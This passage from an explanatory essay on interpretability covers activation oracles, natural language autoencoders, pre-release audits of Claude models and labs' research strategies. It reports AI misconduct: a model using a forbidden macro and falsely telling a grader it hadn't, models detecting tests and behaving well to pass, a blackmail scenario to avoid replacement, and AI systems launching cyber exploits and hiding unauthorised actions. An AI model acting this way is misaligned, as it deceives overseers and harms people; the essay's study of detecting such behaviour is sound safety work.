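The fraction has the direction of v and a length of 1, and multiplying it by ‖h‖ makes it as long as h. The oracle then answers in ordinary words. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the other model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the oracle had to give the words just before or after the activation.

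The oracles were tested on models with secrets. Some models, for example, had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Oracles did at least as well as the best behavioural method on two of the three kinds of secret.

But the oracle always gives an answer, even when it has little information. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a 2026 post by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tested the published oracles on ordinary reasoning and found that about half the answers were too vague to be useful and others were plainly wrong. When a model was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

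Even when an oracle answers correctly, it may have worked out a plausible answer from nearby words it recovered, rather than from the activation itself. An auditor could do that by reading the text. Jakkli and colleagues checked for this with problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. They took short passages from the model's reasoning on the complete version and inserted them word for word into its reasoning on the incomplete one. The model's state still differed between the two, so an oracle that read the state should often have given different answers. But in 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on whether information was missing.

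The oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. On politically sensitive questions about China, its answers were at least as good when Jakkli and colleagues gave it no activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a conference version of the work, proposes this comparison as a standard check.

Better training has helped somewhat. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained an oracle on questions about the model's own reasoning that are hard to answer from the text alone, and gave it activations from five layers instead of one. It was less vague and made things up less often, though still frequently. They also suggest asking the same question several times. On the secret-word test, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight agreed,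 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer. Out of 100 questions, that means about 18 right answers and one wrong, instead of 47 right and 53 wrong. An auditor following up a few leads might well prefer that, but it would miss too much for someone trying to find every fault.

### Descriptions that a second model can turn back into numbers

An auditor has to know what to ask an oracle, and the question gives the oracle a hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, to describe an activation without needing a question. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns the activation into a few paragraphs of text. A second copy, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that text alone.

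They measure success by the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 1 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the score is 0.7. Both copies first learn from summaries Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The verbalizer then tries different descriptions, and training rewards those that improve the reconstruction. The finished NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

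This training doesn't directly reward statements for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewording the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 rhymes the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of that line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activations. About half the time, the model then switched to a different rhyme, usually "mouse" or "house".

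NLAs still make things up at a substantial rate, and more training didn't reduce it. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's plans that way, so they look for support from other methods.

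They also tried NLAs on Marks and colleagues' game, training both the NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text without the fake Oxford documents. Agents with the NLA could find the cause of Haiku's odd habits without searching the training data, while the autoencoder didn't reliably help. But the researchers had adjusted the scoring to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, and the NLA didn't help agents find many more of the habits themselves. The layer also mattered, because an NLA trained on a later one mentioned particular habits but never reward models.

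### What Anthropic found before release

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give several examples of what internal tools revealed in audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the user's mention of vodka looked like a possible cause. But the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This suggested that the model had learned to look for signs of a user's "real" native language. The researchers searched the training data and found questions translated into English whose answers were still in the original language. The NLA helped them find the cause of a fault that was already visible in the transcripts.

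In another test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem by running code, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 before it saw the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the earlier answer influenced the model's response more than the tool's result did. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers doubt that it had planned to deceive.

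The finding about Mythos Preview was more worrying. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The output contained no explanation, but the NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and treated the line as a way to mislead it. A careful reader could have spotted the false statement from the code alone, but the descriptions also provided a likely motive.

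The most systematic results are about whether a model recognises that it is being tested. For each of Opus 4.6's responses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted the response as test-aware if any of them referred to a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's responses never mentioned that it might be in a test.

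Nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed when it should. It generally fell or stayed the same when they made the test questions more realistic. It rose when they shifted the model's activations towards recognising a test and fell when they shifted them away. This supports using the measure to compare tests, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model recognised a fifth of the tests. In one scenario, where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, its written responses mentioned a test more often than the NLA's descriptions did, though the descriptions covered only 50 tokens of a response thousands of tokens long.

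These cases show that internal tools can contribute to a real audit. But Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and nobody knows how many faults the same audits missed, so the cases can't show that the tools detect most problems, which Anthropic's 2027 goal requires.

### How much is a clean result worth?

Shortly after Amodei published his essay, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability will not provide a highly reliable way to detect deception in AI systems far more capable than people. He had once believed that it could. The usual argument for using interpretability is that a deceptive model can fake its behaviour much more easily than its internal processes. Nanda thinks people who argue this hold interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural testing. Models may fool behavioural tests, but interpretability tools also make serious errors, even when the model isn't trying to hide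 anything.

A tool that misses many faults gives only weak evidence when it finds none. Suppose 10 models in 100 have a dangerous fault, and a tool detects half of them and never raises a false alarm. Ninety-five models then get a clean result, and five of those have the fault, so a clean result lowers the risk from 10% to about 5%. If the tool caught 95% of the faults, a clean result would lower the risk to about 0.6%. The best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' test had a success rate of 58%, with ten guesses per run.

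The main reply is that a tool doesn't have to be reliable on its own to be worth using, because it may catch faults that other methods miss. If behavioural tests miss 40% of faults and an internal tool misses 70%, the two together miss 28%, provided their misses are unrelated. Nanda agrees, and recommends combining many imperfect safeguards, including interpretability, monitoring a model's written reasoning, and comparing the answers of several copies of a model.

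The value of the internal tool then depends on how much its findings overlap with those of the other tools. If it catches only faults that behavioural tests already catch, the two together still miss 40%. The results so far are mixed. For the model that was sceptical about AI regulation, the autoencoder would have added little for an agent that already had the best behavioural tools. In the sandbagging game, probes gave some correct signals where reading transcripts had failed. Opus 4.6's unspoken recognition that it was being tested is the clearest case of something its responses didn't show.

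Nanda is less sure about the longer term. His pessimism is about research done by people, and he doesn't feel able to predict what very large numbers of AIs doing research might discover.

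## What do the research teams' own choices say about how near this is?

Researchers commit years of their time to the projects they choose, so their choices may be better evidence than their forecasts. Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced its move in December 2025, and Anthropic's team described a similar move a year later. Other researchers still want to understand networks fully, and OpenAI considered buying one of the companies pursuing that goal.

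### Why DeepMind's team changed course

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), its members regret measuring progress by how well the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations. They could reduce the error, but they didn't know how low it had to be or what a given level of error would let anyone do.

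They now start with a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Then they pick a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress on the problem, and try the simplest methods first. They still explore out of curiosity, but aim to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that can confirm what they found.

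Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass. Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference while the model took the tests:

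v = h(test prompt) − h(real-user prompt)

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the model's activation and α sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Some of that rise could be a side effect of altering the activations, which Nanda and colleagues call a core difficulty in this kind of work. Still, the researchers did not need a catalogue of Sonnet's parts to find a serious flaw in the tests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda said that the field's work towards near-complete understanding had been basically useless for this problem.

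The team also thinks that near-complete reverse-engineering is "far out of reach". It gave five reasons in December 2025, and later work has weakened only some of them:

| Obstacle named by DeepMind's team | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Superposition, especially across layers | Neurons look less tangled than many researchers thought, but the residual stream is still crowded |
| Dictionaries rebuild activations imperfectly | Studying neurons directly avoids this error, but covers only the MLP layers |
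| Self-repair: when researchers remove one part, others make up for it | In one group of six Llama neurons, removing any single neuron made little difference |
| Models now work over many steps and use tools | An attribution graph explains one token |
| Models built to be readable cost too much | Weight-sparse models are easier to read but extremely expensive to train and run |

The team says it can't rule out reaching the goal with more time and investment, and it calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several. Nanda had sounded gloomier in a 2025 interview. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead and saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

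### Why Anthropic's team changed course

Lindsey begins with urgent needs. Developers often catch problems by reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, but this will work less well as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore wants to monitor activations directly.

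The team also investigates incidents. Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led to the decision.

These are reasons to do other work first, and they would apply even if full decomposition were only a few years away. But the team wants most of its work to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, which means by June 2028. If the researchers expected a full account of Claude by then, they would have had a strong reason to keep working on decomposition, because such an account would help with monitoring and investigations.

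We can infer much less about 2030 to 2035, the period in Amodei's forecast. That forecast is about diagnosing faults, and work on monitoring may contribute more to that goal than the old agenda did. The team is also still doing basic research, including attempts to describe how a model works at a higher level than its individual components.

### Who still wants a full account

*An ambitious vision for interpretability* (Gao, 2025) appeared in the same month as DeepMind's post. In it, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, gives his own view, not the company's.

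Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. Full understanding would be more like using a proper debugger, which can quickly show programmers that their assumptions were wrong. Full understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming. Gao also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before it fails, if researchers understand why it works.

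Gao points to rapid progress on circuits. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which had over 1,500 channels in total (64 per head). The MLP layers were left unexplained. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not quite fair, because the team trained the newer models to be readable. Gao writes that even in those models, randomly chosen neurons are generally much less interpretable than those in the selected circuits. A tool that describes every part would have to explain those neurons too.

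Gao's next goal is an interpretable GPT-1. OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018 with 117 million weights, and Kimi K3 has about 24,000 times as many. Gao hopes that understanding one model will make the next one easier to understand, and expects a lot more progress within a few years. But Gao also says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of, and that full understanding "might not even be possible".

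A commenter on the post argued that it isn't possible, because no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The commenter added that even answering one question perfectly would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong.

The Alignment Research Center's programme avoids the first of these problems because it is looking for formal explanations that software could find and use, even if nobody could read them. One kind, called a heuristic argument, is less strict than a proof because it may treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. In the earlier example of 40 layers that each add an error of +1 or −1, a proof has to allow for a total of 40. A heuristic argument would assume the errors are independent, start from the typical total of about 6.3, and revise it if some layers turned out to err in the same direction. Researchers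 hope to use such arguments to estimate how often a model will do something too rare to appear in tests.

The commenter on Gao's post used to be more optimistic about heuristic arguments, but now thinks that self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make them hard in practice. The centre could also succeed without producing a tool that describes what each part does, because its explanations might predict a rare failure without giving a readable account of any neuron.

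Goodfire is more confident. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that the tools needed to design AI systems intentionally can be built before superintelligent models are in wide use. That deadline depends on how fast AI advances, so it could be decades away or very close. The company's research covers several approaches, including studying neurons and decomposing weights, which suggests that it doesn't regard the choice of method as settled.

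### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times. That summer, OpenAI's staff had rushed to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI.

OpenAI has announced something more modest than an acquisition. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that will evaluate the alignment of its models, their safeguards and its monitoring systems. The assessors work on site in a secure environment, under rules that include disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. These rules are particularly relevant to Goodfire, because a company that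 hopes to be bought by OpenAI has a reason not to embarrass it.

The talks show that OpenAI was prepared to consider a very high price for Goodfire's staff and technology, but they are weak evidence that a full account of a model is near. OpenAI needed to explain particular incidents, and partial tools might be enough for that. Altman's interest in Cammarata's work suggests that the neuron research was part of Goodfire's appeal, but a rich company might pay billions for even a small chance of a breakthrough. Anthropic has also backed Goodfire, so it has a stake in Goodfire's approach even though its own team has changed direction.

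### From strategy to timeline

A team might give up on full reverse-engineering because the goal is far away, because other work is more urgent, or because partial tools are good enough. DeepMind's team gives all three reasons. It calls the goal far out of reach. It particularly values work that could become useful within two to five years, in case AGI arrives that soon, and it takes the Sonnet case as evidence that partial understanding can be enough. The team now considers its strongest argument to be that the new approach seems to have more impact. The needs Lindsey describes at Anthropic fall under urgency.

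DeepMind's statement is therefore the more direct evidence of how near these tools are, but it came eleven months before Goodfire published its measurements of neurons. Those measurements address part of DeepMind's case but leave most of it unaffected.

A team could abandon a project it expected to succeed just because it needed results sooner. Suppose researchers were certain they could fully explain a large model in six years, but thought there was a 70% chance they would need the explanation within three. They would then expect the work to arrive too late in most cases.

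Continuing with full reverse-engineering doesn't show that a team thinks success is near, either. If a full account were worth 20 times as much as a partial tool, a 10% chance of getting the account would be worth more than a 90% chance of getting the tool (0.1 × 20 = 2, compared with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9). Gao argues similarly that the point of research is to make big bets that could bring big gains. Jacob Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center even though he thinks researchers understand almost nothing of how top models work.

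The teams' choices can also affect the timeline, because full understanding will probably take longer if most researchers leave, however hard it turns out to be. A commenter on DeepMind's Alignment Forum post objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, and that planning for results within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. DeepMind's team claims that one more researcher will usually do more good by working on a measurable safety problem, but it doesn't want everyone to leave.

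### Would AI researchers change the calculation?

A research programme that is too slow for people might be practical for thousands of AI agents. Another commenter on Gao's post suggested judging a research direction by whether it could produce useful results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. By that standard, work that looks very limited today might still be promising.

Agents are much more useful when software can check their work. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half the time, and its attempts are independent. If a test can recognise a correct result, three attempts will give the researcher at least one about 88% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Without a test, the researcher has no reliable way to choose among the three answers, and one picked at random will be correct 50% of the time.

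Parts of interpretability do have such tests. Software can measure whether a circuit reproduces a model's output, or whether a description predicts a neuron's activations on new text. Agents could use those scores to improve circuits and descriptions quickly, and DeepMind's team already counts the use of agents for some investigations as progress. If Gao's stronger tests were automated, agents could work on those too.

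No existing test can show that an explanation is right in general. A description can score well even if it misses a second function that the neuron performs only rarely, and even experts' published explanations can be wrong. More agents would produce more explanations, but without better tests they would also produce more that are convincing but wrong.

Researchers can narrow this gap by using an explanation to make a prediction that could fail. Nanda and colleagues suggest, for example, using an explanation to find the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively. An agent could try thousands of such changes and measure the results, but it might learn to pass the test without solving the problem. They give the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions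 but miss a model that deceived people strategically without putting the thought into words.
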